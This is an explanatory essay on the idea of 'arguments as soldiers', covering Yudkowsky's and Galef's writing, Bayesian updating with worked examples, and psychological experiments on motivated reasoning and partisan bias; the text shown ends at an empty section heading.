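# Arguments as Soldiers: Motivated Conflict and Truth-Seeking in Online Discussion

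## Where the phrase comes from and what it means

Treating arguments as soldiers means accepting or attacking them based on which side they help rather than how well they support their conclusion. A person with this habit welcomes a weak argument from an ally and looks for faults in a strong one from an opponent. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, who used it in two 2007 blog posts. It has since become common on Less Wrong, the discussion site that now hosts both posts, and in the surrounding "rationalist" community, whose members try to notice and correct their own reasoning errors. The habit is much older than the internet and is not specific to politics. Football supporters have it when they argue over a penalty, and so do scientists with a theory to protect. Psychologists study much of the same behavior as "motivated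 reasoning", and the next section covers their experiments.

### Two posts and an older metaphor

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) warned people who write about reasoning against using political examples. He called politics an extension of war by other means, reversing Clausewitz's maxim. In his account, people who have picked a side feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, because doing otherwise is "like stabbing your soldiers in the back". He wrote that people who weigh evidence calmly at work start chanting slogans once a question has a Blue answer and a Green one, the colours standing for any two parties.

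His example of a needless provocation was a textbook puzzle from artificial intelligence. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Was he a pacifist? The puzzle illustrates how to reason when two general rules conflict, and any other pair of conflicting rules would have worked as well. Yudkowsky guessed that the puzzle's author had simply enjoyed a dig at the other party, and in doing so had made Republican students feel unwelcome. He offered no evidence about the author's motive, and the guess is rather uncharitable. Still, a student who resents the example has less attention left for the logic.

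Yudkowsky argued that the habit evolved because being on the wrong side of a political quarrel could get our distant ancestors killed, and that we bring the same instincts to a discussion of the minimum wage. This explanation is plausible but very hard to test. Julia Galef, whose book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) brought the idea to a wider public, said much the same in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021). She is wary of evolutionary arguments, and her own case relies only on the fact that it feels good to conclude that one's tribe is right. The phrase "arguments are soldiers" doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation either, since it only describes how people behave.

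The war imagery is older than the blog. In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson opened *Metaphors We Live By* with the metaphor ARGUMENT IS WAR. English speakers attack positions, demolish arguments, shoot claims down and call them indefensible. Lakoff and Johnson held that the metaphor also shapes how people argue, because people win and lose arguments, plan strategies and abandon one line of attack for another. For contrast, they imagined a culture that treats argument as a dance, with performers who aim for balance and grace, and they suspected that we would not see these people as arguing at all.

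Their evidence is mostly linguistic, so it is better evidence of how people talk than of whether the talk shapes what they do. For example, someone can say "you've demolished my argument" gratefully and change their mind. In the ordinary metaphor, people fight with or over arguments. Yudkowsky's version adds loyalty, because the arguments themselves are the soldiers and their own side owes them protection. Demolishing a bad argument is good practice for someone who wants the truth, but defending one because it is ours is a problem.

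### How evidence ought to move a belief

To say what goes wrong we need some account of an argument doing its proper job. The usual one in Yudkowsky's circle is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It needs two inputs. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When we write probabilities as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

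posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The "posterior" is the belief after accounting for the evidence. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A positive result multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The patient is still more likely healthy than sick, even though the result was evidence of sickness. A negative result is seven times more common among the healthy (70% against 10%), so the odds after one are 1 to 28, a probability of a little over 3%.

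The calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient hopes to be well or on who ordered the test. Before the test, the chance of a positive result is 42% and the chance of a negative one is 58%. If we average the two possible later beliefs, weighted by those chances, we get 20%, which is where we started. This average always equals the starting belief, a law Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, another 2007 post. So nobody can expect, on average, to become more confident after seeing the evidence, and if one result would raise a belief, the opposite result has to lower it.

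### The habit and its signs

More exactly, a person who treats arguments as soldiers bases an argument's likelihood ratio on which side it helps. They count an argument for their own side as strong before asking how probable the same evidence would be if the claim were false. They give an argument for the other side a ratio of 1, meaning it counts as no evidence at all. Nobody does this with numbers, but observers can see the habit.

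In a town deciding whether to close its main street to cars, a supporter of the closure who treats arguments as soldiers endorses every argument for it, including silly ones and ones that contradict each other. The supporter also attacks every argument against it, and if an argument is sound, attacks the person who made it. Most tellingly, the supporter won't admit that the closure has any drawbacks. When a shopkeeper points out that deliveries will be harder, the supporter replies that they will be easier. An opponent with the same habit denies that closing the street to cars would make it any safer for a child on a bicycle.

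Another sign, which follows from the conservation law, is that the person counts a result and its opposite as support for the same claim. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were said to put on a show of virtue. Both fear and calm in prison also counted as proof. Spee could see the pattern because he sat with many prisoners. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of the reasoning and might have found it sensible. Likewise, the habit rarely shows in a single online comment but might show in a year of them.

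These signs are not proof. Someone who attacks every argument for a flat Earth is right to, because those arguments are bad. So we need to know when to expect the arguments to be one-sided.

### The shop that sells banned products

Yudkowsky's second post, *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, starts from a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for stores that could sell otherwise banned products. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for it: people have a right to run their own lives, bureaucrats further their careers by prohibiting things, and legislators are as biased as anyone else. But he replied that some poor, honest mother of five without much education would still walk in, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die. He meant this only as a prediction, but some people took it as support for regulation.

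The prediction concerns only what will happen if the shops open. A supporter of the shops can accept it and still hold that prohibition does more harm, since it raises prices and gives regulators power to abuse, or that an adult's freedom outweighs the risk. An opponent can accept it and conclude that the shops should stay shut. The decision depends on all the harms and benefits, and the woman's death is one of the harms. So a supporter who insists that she won't die, or that hardly anyone will, is disputing a fact they could accept without changing their conclusion, and their only objection to it is that the other side can use it.

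The people who misheard Yudkowsky made a natural inference, since a death is a reason against the shops, and someone who raises a drawback just after hearing a proposal is usually objecting to it. Their mistake was to treat a reason against the shops as a verdict against them, as if only opponents would mention a drawback. Once people expect this reaction, they have a motive to keep quiet about the drawbacks of whatever they favour.

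Yudkowsky noticed that people can deny a policy's downside by changing either the facts or the morality. They change the morality when they say that a customer who walks past signs reading "Things In This Store May Kill You" has only herself to blame and deserves what she gets. If that were true, the shops would have no downside, which ought to make their supporters suspicious. Some supporters of regulation also deny any downside when they claim that we can train regulators to choose rationally and always in the consumer's interest. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to say that the death is horrible, that she didn't deserve it, and that the shops should stay open anyway because the calculated benefits outweigh the harm. He couldn't imagine a politician saying this. His point also holds if the calculation favors closing the shops.

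### Facts, policies and events with many causes

Yudkowsky's example of a question of fact is whether life on Earth arose by natural selection. Either it did or it didn't, and strong evidence is by definition the sort we expect to find on one side only. If natural selection happened, it produced the fossils, the finches whose beaks suit their food, and the genetic code that living things share. Because these observations have a common cause, each one should make us expect the next to agree with it. The effects of a policy don't have to agree in this way. Closing the main street will make it quieter, but the quiet does nothing to get the bread delivered. A policy can be right and still have several bad effects, because its being right doesn't produce the effects. So when somebody lists a dozen benefits and no drawbacks for a large policy, we probably learn more about how they made the list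 than about the policy.

Even on a question of fact, one-sided evidence need not be unanimous. In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Yudkowsky considers the theory that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. If the theory is true, about one toss in twenty will still come up tails and count as evidence against it. If the alternative is a fair coin, each head favours the biased coin by 1.9 to 1, and each tail favours the fair coin by 10 to 1. Nineteen heads and one tail together favour the biased coin by nearly 20,000 to 1, so its defender can readily admit that the tail counted against the theory. Someone who explains the tail away instead is treating arguments as soldiers, even though the theory doesn't need that defence.

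The truth about a policy need not lie halfway between the parties. Yudkowsky also warns against a related failure, in which some people think it wise to compromise evenly between whichever two positions get the most airtime. Policies may have lopsided costs and benefits, and if they never did, we could not choose between them. Seat belts bruise people and occasionally injure them badly, but the case for wearing one is still overwhelming. Yudkowsky objects to denying that the smaller of the two, whether costs or benefits, exists at all, because this leads people to think the balance tilts much further than it does.

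The researcher Stefan Schubert has extended the argument to events with many causes, which resemble policies more than other facts do. His main example is Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which explains why farming first arose in the Fertile Crescent by eight advantages of the region, including its large-seeded plants, its range of elevations and its big animals that people could domesticate. Diamond gives no factor that told against the region. But farming did not cause the mountains or the animals, so the factors need not all favour the region. Schubert thinks it too good to be true that all eight do, and he suspects confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice or trust evidence for what one already believes more than evidence against it. He gives a similar example from football. Manchester City won the English league in 2012 only on goal difference, with a goal in the 94th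 minute of the last match, yet a Swedish pundit then gave four or five reasons why City were the better team, enough that one would expect them to have finished many points ahead.

Information theory supports part of this. Suppose eight regions were equally likely to develop farming first. Identifying the one that did takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers. Independent causes can supply at most three bits in total, so eight equal causes can supply at most 0.375 bits each. Most of the causes in a long list of independent ones must therefore be weak.

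Schubert's readers raised some good objections. When people ask why something happened, they usually want its causes, and explanations conventionally leave out the obstacles to stay brief. The advantages may also not be independent, as Schubert acknowledged: a region with many kinds of plants will probably have many kinds of animals. And historians may choose to write about the Fertile Crescent because the advantages occurred together there. These objections make it risky to infer bias from one author's list. They are weaker when someone uses the explanation to make predictions, since a forecaster also needs to know about the obstacles.

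### Soldiers and scouts

Galef paired the image of the soldier with that of the scout. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decisions. She began, as she told Clearer Thinking, with the naive idea that people would reason better once they had learned about biases and fallacies. But anyone who reads internet forums can see people accuse each other of fallacies without ever checking their own reasoning for them. She came to think that people lacked the motive to reason well. In what she calls *soldier mindset*, a person reasons to defend what they already believe, or would like to be true, against any evidence that threatens it. In *scout mindset*, a person reasons to find out what is true, as a scout tries to draw as accurate a map as possible.

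Everyone is in each mindset at times. Someone looking up the address of an appointment is a scout, because a wrong answer would make them late and they don't care which street it's on. On a political question, the same person gains nothing directly from being right, but gains a good deal of approval from friends by sharing their belief. Deciding whether to leave a partner is harder, because the truth matters enormously and one of the answers is so painful. Galef thinks people switch between the two mindsets when they face that decision.

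Treating arguments as soldiers is the form soldier mindset takes when there are sides, but soldier mindset doesn't require an opponent. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten quotes Galef on a week she spent avoiding an apology to a friend. She sometimes told herself that the friend hadn't noticed, and sometimes that the friend had already forgiven her. She was defending a conclusion she wanted, though no one was opposing her. She stopped when she drafted the apology in her head, found it bearable, and saw that she ought to make it.

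A scout also has a side, and may hope that the enemy is weak, but has to report what is there. Alexander retells the book's story of Intel, whose executives admitted among themselves that they couldn't beat their Japanese competitors at memory chips and moved the company into microprocessors. They stayed loyal to Intel while thinking like scouts about how to serve it.

Walter Foley, reviewing *The Scout Mindset*, credits the psychologist Tom Gilovich with one way to recognize motivated reasoning. When we hope a claim is true, we ask "Can I believe this?" and look for reasons to accept it, but when we hope it is false, we ask "Must I believe this?" and look for reasons to reject it. Galef's tests are meant to reveal when we switch questions, by changing one detail of a case without changing its merits.

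Julia Galef's *selective sceptic test* is to ask whether you would find the same evidence credible if it supported the opposite view. In Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022), Jon Hersey recounts how she caught herself failing it. She came across a study that supposedly showed that soldier mindset makes people more successful, checked its methods, and found many flaws. Then she grudgingly imagined that the study had found the opposite, and realized that she would have tried to fit it into her book. She went back to the studies she had planned to cite in support of her own view and discarded most of them.

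In the *double standard test*, I ask whether I would excuse this scandal if it involved the other party's politician. In the *conformity test*, I imagine that someone I agree with has dropped the view, and ask whether I would still hold it and could defend it to them. In the *outsider test*, I imagine a stranger in my position and ask what they would do. In the *status quo bias test*, I suppose the change I am resisting has already happened and ask whether I would go to the trouble of undoing it. Alexander tried this on his fondness for inches and Fahrenheit, and decided that if America were already metric, everyone would think a proposal to adopt them was mad.

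The tests depend on the honesty of the person who runs them. Alexander also qualifies the selective sceptic test, since equal evidence does not always deserve equal belief. He would believe a friend who reported a coyote in the California hills and doubt one who reported a polar bear, because his priors differ, not because he is partisan. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look again, and sometimes the doubt will turn out to be fair.

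### Lying, trolling, rudeness and conviction

People often use "arguments as soldiers" to criticise bad behaviour in a dispute in general, but the idea is distinct from four similar ones.

Someone who treats arguments as soldiers may be completely sincere, unlike a liar, who asserts what they believe to be false. Galef's example is the case of Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom the French army convicted as a German spy in the 1890s. One handwriting expert matched his writing to an incriminating paper and a second disagreed, but the investigators dismissed the second because he had connections to Jewish bankers. When the leaks resumed after Dreyfus had been sent to Devil's Island, his prosecutors concluded that there was a new traitor with similar handwriting. Galef holds that these men had not set out to frame anyone and thought their inquiry was objective. Major Hubert-Joseph Henry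 did lie later, forging a letter to support the conviction. A campaigner who knows that an objection is sound but publicly calls it nonsense is both lying and treating the objection as an enemy soldier.

A troll wants a reaction and may not care who wins. Suppose a town is arguing over whether to make cycle helmets compulsory, and a prankster with no opinion posts that helmets overheat the brain. Several opponents of the rule rush to defend the claim, though they would have laughed at a claim like it from the other side. The defenders are treating an argument as a soldier, while the prankster is trolling.

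Rudeness is a matter of manner, and a rude critic can still be right. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Galef for Clearer Thinking, described readers who leave needlessly nasty criticisms of his essays. He sometimes thanks them and says the point was interesting, which surprises them so much that they apologize. A moderator who watches only for tone will reprimand a rude critic who is right instead of a correspondent who warmly thanks everyone but never concedes a point.

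Firm conviction is the hardest to distinguish from treating arguments as soldiers, because from outside it also looks like a refusal to budge. The Patheos post *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope* (2013) describes an exercise from a rationality workshop. A stranger at a party who believes in astrology talks to you for a while and then correctly guesses the month and year of your birth. You remain sceptical because you have read studies in which people couldn't pick out their own horoscopes, and the stranger may have looked you up beforehand. The post argues that you are entitled to remain sceptical, but that the guess still counts as evidence for astrology, because a wrong guess would have counted against it.

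Suppose, using invented figures, that your prior odds on astrology are one to a million, and that a lucky guesser who can judge your age to within five years has one chance in sixty of being right. If astrologers never miss when astrology is true, a correct guess multiplies the odds by 60, to about one to 17,000. You can admit that the guess is evidence for astrology and still think astrology is almost certainly false. Four correct guesses in a row, with no chance to look up the answers beforehand, would multiply the original odds by nearly 13 million and make astrology more likely than not. A sceptic who still hadn't moved could no longer justify that by pointing to the prior.

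## Motivated reasoning and how it differs from reasonable doubt

For about half a century, psychologists have run experiments to distinguish well-founded doubt, like the astrology sceptic's, from doubt that comes from hoping an argument is wrong. They usually show people evidence on an issue those people care about and ask them how good the evidence is. People reliably rate evidence more highly when they like its conclusion, but it has been much harder to show that liking the conclusion causes the higher rating.

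### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

Motivated reasoning means letting the conclusion one wants to reach shape how one handles evidence. By the 1970s many psychologists thought they had observed this in experiments, but critics could explain the results without assuming that people's wishes had affected their reasoning. For example, a student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride. But if she has usually done well, an unfair exam is also a likely explanation, and someone with no stake in the matter might agree with her.

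Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered the critics by proposing how wishes could influence beliefs. She distinguished *accuracy goals*, where a person wants the correct conclusion whatever it is, from *directional goals*, where a person wants a particular conclusion. In her account, both affect which beliefs, rules and strategies people apply to a question. People with accuracy goals use those they think most appropriate, while people with directional goals use those most likely to give them the answer they want.

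To create an accuracy goal, experimenters give people more reason to avoid being wrong without making any answer more attractive. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, for example, gave people the evidence in a simulated murder trial. Jurors in such studies tend to rely too heavily on whatever they hear first, but people who expected to justify their verdict to others did so less. An accuracy goal helps only if people know a better way to reason and can use it. In another experiment, by Tetlock and Boettger, irrelevant facts made people's predictions less extreme. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions, because they had thought harder about all the information, including the irrelevant facts.

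Kunda proposed that people with a directional goal try to justify the conclusion they want with a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias comes from how they gather material for that case. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her sort of personality suits academic life. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite, and would have done so if she had wanted to. Kunda called the result an "illusion of objectivity", a term she took from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg. It explains how someone can treat arguments as soldiers and still be sincere.

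Kunda describes an experiment that shows both the bias and its limits. People read an article about caffeine and disease. Heavy caffeine consumers found it less persuasive if it linked caffeine to disease, and light consumers found it less persuasive if it said that caffeine protected against disease. Readers who disliked the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods lower, including the sample size and the prestige of the institution. But they still rated its strong features above its weak ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, they distorted the likelihood ratio but still based it partly on the evidence.

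Kunda counted any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning as a possible motive. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes whether that is too broad as an open question. A coffee drinker may resist bad news about coffee because she enjoys a cup, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how she sees herself. Some researchers think the link to identity fully explains motivated reasoning. Others point to a similar effect in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with identity, though nobody knows whether the mechanism is the same.

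### Where a wish can get in

Suppose a woman has paid the deposit on a riverside house and wants to believe it won't flood. Her wish can affect what she looks up, how carefully she checks it, what she remembers, and when she decides she has looked enough.

She may search for news of the town's flood defences but not of its floods. When William Hart and colleagues pooled the experiments on such choices in 2009, the odds of people choosing congenial material were nearly twice the odds of their choosing uncongenial material. But Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people also read the other side to keep an eye on it or to find something to attack. In one line of research, highly prejudiced people paid close attention to facts that contradicted their stereotypes in order to explain them away. A varied reading list may therefore belong to someone seeking the truth or to someone preparing to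 argue.

People may check evidence harder when it is unwelcome. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this by timing people as they judged arguments. They asked 112 Michigan students for their views on 45 statements and picked seven issues on which the students divided about evenly. Some weeks later, 54 of the students came back to judge 14 short arguments on a computer, one for each side of each issue. On the death penalty, the argument for abolition was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the argument against was that an executed murderer can't commit another crime. In this experiment and a second one, people spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, did more to refute them, and judged them weaker.

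Edwards and Smith's explanation is that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for something that would undermine it, and rates it lower because of what they find. Readers don't search this way when they agree with an argument. Each objection they find may be sound, but their ratings are still skewed because they haven't looked for objections to the arguments they agree with.

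Their model doesn't assume that people want a particular conclusion, however. A clash with an existing belief is enough to start the search, and they left open whether people also have a motive to undermine the argument. The house buyer might check a flood map twice merely because it surprised her, which is often sensible. But they also found that the size and form of the bias depended on how strongly people felt about an issue, which suggests that surprise isn't the full explanation.

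She can also change the standard she applies without spending any more time. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of a voter who compares a politician he dislikes with how politicians ought to behave, and one he likes with how other politicians actually behave. Both comparisons are legitimate, and he could defend either one.

The evidence that people remember things selectively is weaker. A meta-analysis of many studies found that people remember information that fits their views only slightly better than other information, and the size of the effect varied a lot between studies. People have a reason to forget an awkward fact, but also a reason to remember it, since they may need to answer it. The buyer, for example, may know the date of every flood in the town because she has had to explain each one to her mother.

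Motivated reasoning can affect when a person stops looking for evidence. In a 1992 study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students dipped a strip of paper in their own saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who believed that no change meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed that no change meant they were healthy. This could happen without students misjudging any evidence, as long as they were more easily satisfied by the result they wanted.

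On its own, though, stopping early does limited damage. Suppose the buyer starts at even odds that the house is safe, weighs every piece of evidence correctly, and stops as soon as the odds reach 3 to 1 in favour. If the house is in fact unsafe, the chance that she ever reaches that point is at most one in three, however long she looks. When she does reach it, 3 to 1 is the correct odds given the evidence she has seen, though she has passed up further information. She starts to mislead herself if she also gives each welcome report a little more weight than it deserves.

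People's wishes might also affect how much they change a belief after judging the evidence. Some researchers report that people change their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Critics reply that this pattern may be a statistical artefact of the studies' designs. Others suspect that people can't control this step at all, so that any bias must arise earlier, when they choose and judge the evidence.

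### How small biases multiply

The bias is modest in most of these experiments, but it matters more if it repeats. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence, so we also multiply any errors in those ratios.

Suppose the buyer starts at odds of 1 to 1 and finds ten pieces of evidence that together balance exactly, so her odds shouldn't change. She shades each piece in her favour by a factor of 1.2. A report that favours the house by 2 to 1 counts as 2.4 to 1, and a report that goes against it by 2 to 1 counts as only about 1.7 to 1. Neither judgement looks unreasonable. But 1.2 multiplied by itself ten times is about 6.2, so she ends up roughly 86% sure that the house is safe, when she should be 50% sure. If she stops looking once she reaches 3 to 1, the shading alone is enough to get her there by the seventh piece, and she can call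 the solicitor without seeing the rest.

Biases at different stages can combine in the same way. If she also finds more good reports than bad ones and later remembers the good ones slightly better, the effects multiply, provided they all favor the same conclusion. Friends who recommend articles to her add to the bias, because they have slanted their own evidence before passing it on.

The arithmetic is sound, but the factor of 1.2 is an assumption. Experimenters ask people to rate arguments, and nobody knows exactly how to convert half a point on a seven-point scale into a likelihood ratio. No experiment has followed people through every stage on one question for months. Kunda's constraint should also limit the bias at some point, since a water mark on the living-room wall is hard to interpret in a biased way. The calculation shows that a bias too small to notice in any single judgement could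 decide the outcome, but not how often this happens.

### The same study with the opposite result

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on the subject. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated it with online participants in 2014 and described the original design alongside their own.

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student saw two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it did and the other that it didn't. For each study, the student first read a card with the result and reported any change of view. The student then read a description of the method with some criticisms, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. The experimenters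 swapped the methods between the two results, so some students saw the pro-deterrence result come from a comparison of neighbouring states and others from a comparison of murder rates over time. This meant that a preference for one method couldn't explain the ratings.

Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and so did both sides when Guess and Coppock reran the experiment with 118 people:

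| Average rating of how convincing the study was | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

After reading everything, the students who supported the death penalty also reported having moved an average of 1.5 points further in favour of it, and the opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing camps more extreme. This second result has held up much less well than the first.

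In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published experiments on how students judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They asked the students to put their feelings aside and judge arguments on both sides as fairly as they could, but the students still thought the arguments on their own side were stronger. When they could choose what to read, they tended to pick sources that shared their view. Those with the firmest opinions and the most political knowledge spent about 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault.

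Many people are sure that one side of politics is more biased than the other, and they may be right. When Peter Ditto and his colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican, members of each party rated the other as a good deal more biased. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. It included only experiments with matched information, in which everyone judged the same material except for whether it favoured the left or the right. Some experiments varied a study's result, as in the death penalty experiment, and others varied a label, such as which party backed a policy. Geoffrey Cohen, for instance, told Democrats and Republicans that most of one party's members of Congress strongly backed a certain welfare policy, and people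 liked the policy better when their own party backed it.

The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how highly people rated it was .245. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the welcome version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the unwelcome version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if welcomeness made no difference. The correlation was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, which the researchers treated as equivalent. The pattern held across topics and methods.

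Most of the original researchers had not compared the two sides. Only 11 of the 48 articles gave enough information to calculate separate figures for each side, so Ditto and colleagues had to ask the other researchers for data, and they got none for ten articles. They also left Taber and Lodge out of the total, because the arguments for and against gun control had different content and one set might have been better. The participants in all 51 experiments were American, but Trucharte, Valiente and colleagues (2025), in *Heart over Mind*, found a similar pattern in Spain during the pandemic. They showed 891 voters statements by politicians of the left and right, followed by actions that seemed to contradict those statements. Voters on each side saw more contradiction in the other side's politicians. Both groups softened their judgments after reading an explanation that excused the politician.

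### Two readers and one source

The critics of the 1970s would recognise this. A Spanish voter who has concluded over many years that one party's leaders rarely keep their word has reason to see a broken promise where someone else sees a misunderstanding. Scott Alexander had good reason to doubt the friend who reported a polar bear. For the same reason, people with different priors should rate the same source differently, and the size of the difference can be calculated.

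Imagine a source that is equally likely to be always right or to answer by flipping a coin. Ann and Ben hear it say that a claim is false. Before that, Ann was 90% sure the claim was true and Ben was 10% sure.

If the claim is true, only the coin-flipping kind could deny it, and it would do so half the time, so the chance of a denial is one in four. If the claim is false, the reliable kind always denies it and the coin-flipping kind does so half the time, so the chance is three in four. The likelihood ratio for the claim is therefore 1:3 for both Ann and Ben. Ann's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she is now 75% sure. Ben's fall from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 4%.

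They also learn something about the source. Ann thought that a reliable source had only a 10% chance of denying the claim, while a coin-flipper had a 50% chance. She now thinks it is five times likelier to be a coin-flipper, which leaves a 17% chance that it is reliable. Ben thought that a reliable source had a 90% chance of denying the claim, so he gives it a 64% chance of being reliable. The full set of possibilities looks like this:

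| | Source says | Belief afterwards | Chance that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (90% sure) | the claim is true | 96% | 64% |
| Ann (90% sure) | the claim is false | 75% | 17% |
| Ben (10% sure) | the claim is true | 25% | 17% |
| Ben (10% sure) | the claim is false | 4% | 64% |

Neither of them is biased, since neither wants a particular answer to be true and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. Yet each rates the same source at 64% when it agrees with them and 17% when it doesn't. If an experimenter took a group of people who think exactly like Ann and gave half of them the report they agree with and half the one they disagree with, their ratings would appear to show a large partisan bias.

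The difference also carries over to other subjects. Suppose the source denies an unrelated claim that Ann and Ben both thought had a 50% chance of being true. Ann then thinks there is a 58% chance that the claim is false, and Ben thinks there is an 82% chance. Two people can reasonably come to trust quite different newspapers in this way, and each may see the other as a textbook case of motivated reasoning.

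Ann still can't reasonably call the source 17% likely to be reliable and stay 90% sure of the claim. There is a five-in-six chance that the source is a coin-flipper, in which case she stays at 90%, and a one-in-six chance that it is always right, in which case the claim is false. Her overall confidence should therefore be 75%. She also can't keep dismissing such sources indefinitely. If a second source of the same sort, independent of the first, also denies the claim, her confidence should drop to 50%, and a third denial should take it to 25%.

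Unlike Ann, real people aren't told in advance how reliable a source is. Jonathan Baron and John Jost raised this objection in *False Equivalence*, their 2019 reply to the meta-analysis. They argued that matched-information experiments don't establish bias, since participants may be responding reasonably given what they already believe, and that other research does show differences between left and right. Ditto and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that explanations based on priors are notoriously difficult to rule out completely. To make such explanations less plausible, they counted only ratings of the information itself, such as a study's quality, and left out experiments that only measured people's general attitude afterwards. That helps, but priors can reasonably affect ratings of quality too, as they do when Ann rates the source.

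The meta-analysis is good evidence that left and right respond to unwelcome information in much the same way, but weaker evidence that this response is a fault. People who cite it to accuse an opponent of motivated reasoning are claiming more than the result supports, yet the accusation has still become a weapon in arguments.

### Telling wishes from expectations

The obvious remedy is to ask people separately what they expect and what they want. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto did this. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some knew the study's result and some didn't. Among those who knew it, both expectations and wishes affected the ratings. We would guess as much from everyday life, where plenty of people support a policy while privately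 doubting that it will do much. But measuring expectations and wishes separately doesn't show that they are independent. Someone may expect a policy to work because they want it to, or want it because they expect it to work.

The economist Michael Thaler found a cleverer method in an experiment he called *The Fake News Effect*. He first asked people to guess a number that bears on a political question, choosing it so that they thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below it. They then got a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always says the opposite. Participants then estimated the probability that their message came from the truthful source.

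Suppose someone guesses that a country has 300 murders a year, thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that, and receives the message "higher". A truthful source would send this message if the figure was above 300, and a lying source would send it if the figure was below 300. She gave each a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still think there is a 50% chance that the source is truthful. This holds whatever her prior beliefs about the number of murders, because Thaler's question compares the true figure with her own guess, so Ann and Ben would both answer 50%.

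Participants in Thaler's experiment thought a message more likely to be truthful when it pointed in the direction their politics favoured, on subjects that included climate change, immigration, crime, income mobility, racial discrimination and gun laws. The design leaves little room for the explanation that they merely expected one answer more than the other, but it depends on people giving an honest middle guess. If supporters of both parties shaded their guesses towards something more respectable than they really believed, a message in their party's direction would rightly strike them as a bit more credible. That seems a strained explanation for a result across so many topics, and I think the experiment is the best single piece of evidence that people's wishes partly shape their beliefs.

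Experimenters can also create the motive themselves. In 2002 Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan gave people a logic puzzle in which they had to turn over the cards that could prove a rule false, a task that most people get wrong. For some, the rule implied that people with their own personality score die young. About half of them chose the right cards, compared with roughly 15% of those whom the rule did not threaten. The threatened people already had the skill to test the rule, and wanting it to be false led them to use it.

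In older experiments, people who freely argued for something they didn't believe drifted towards believing it. Kunda reports that this drift disappeared when experimenters gave people a tranquilliser, and shrank when people could blame their unease on something else. If people were only reasoning from their priors, the tranquilliser shouldn't have affected the drift.

The content of an objection sometimes shows that the doubt is motivated. In the five experiments of *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026), 7,040 people read scientific abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome the conclusion was. Offended readers were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that evidence could settle the question. They also endorsed complaints that contradicted each other, and claims modelled on Schopenhauer's tricks for winning arguments and on the CIA's advice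 to saboteurs. A low prior is a good reason to doubt a surprising result, but not to call clear writing incomprehensible or to endorse contradictory objections.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

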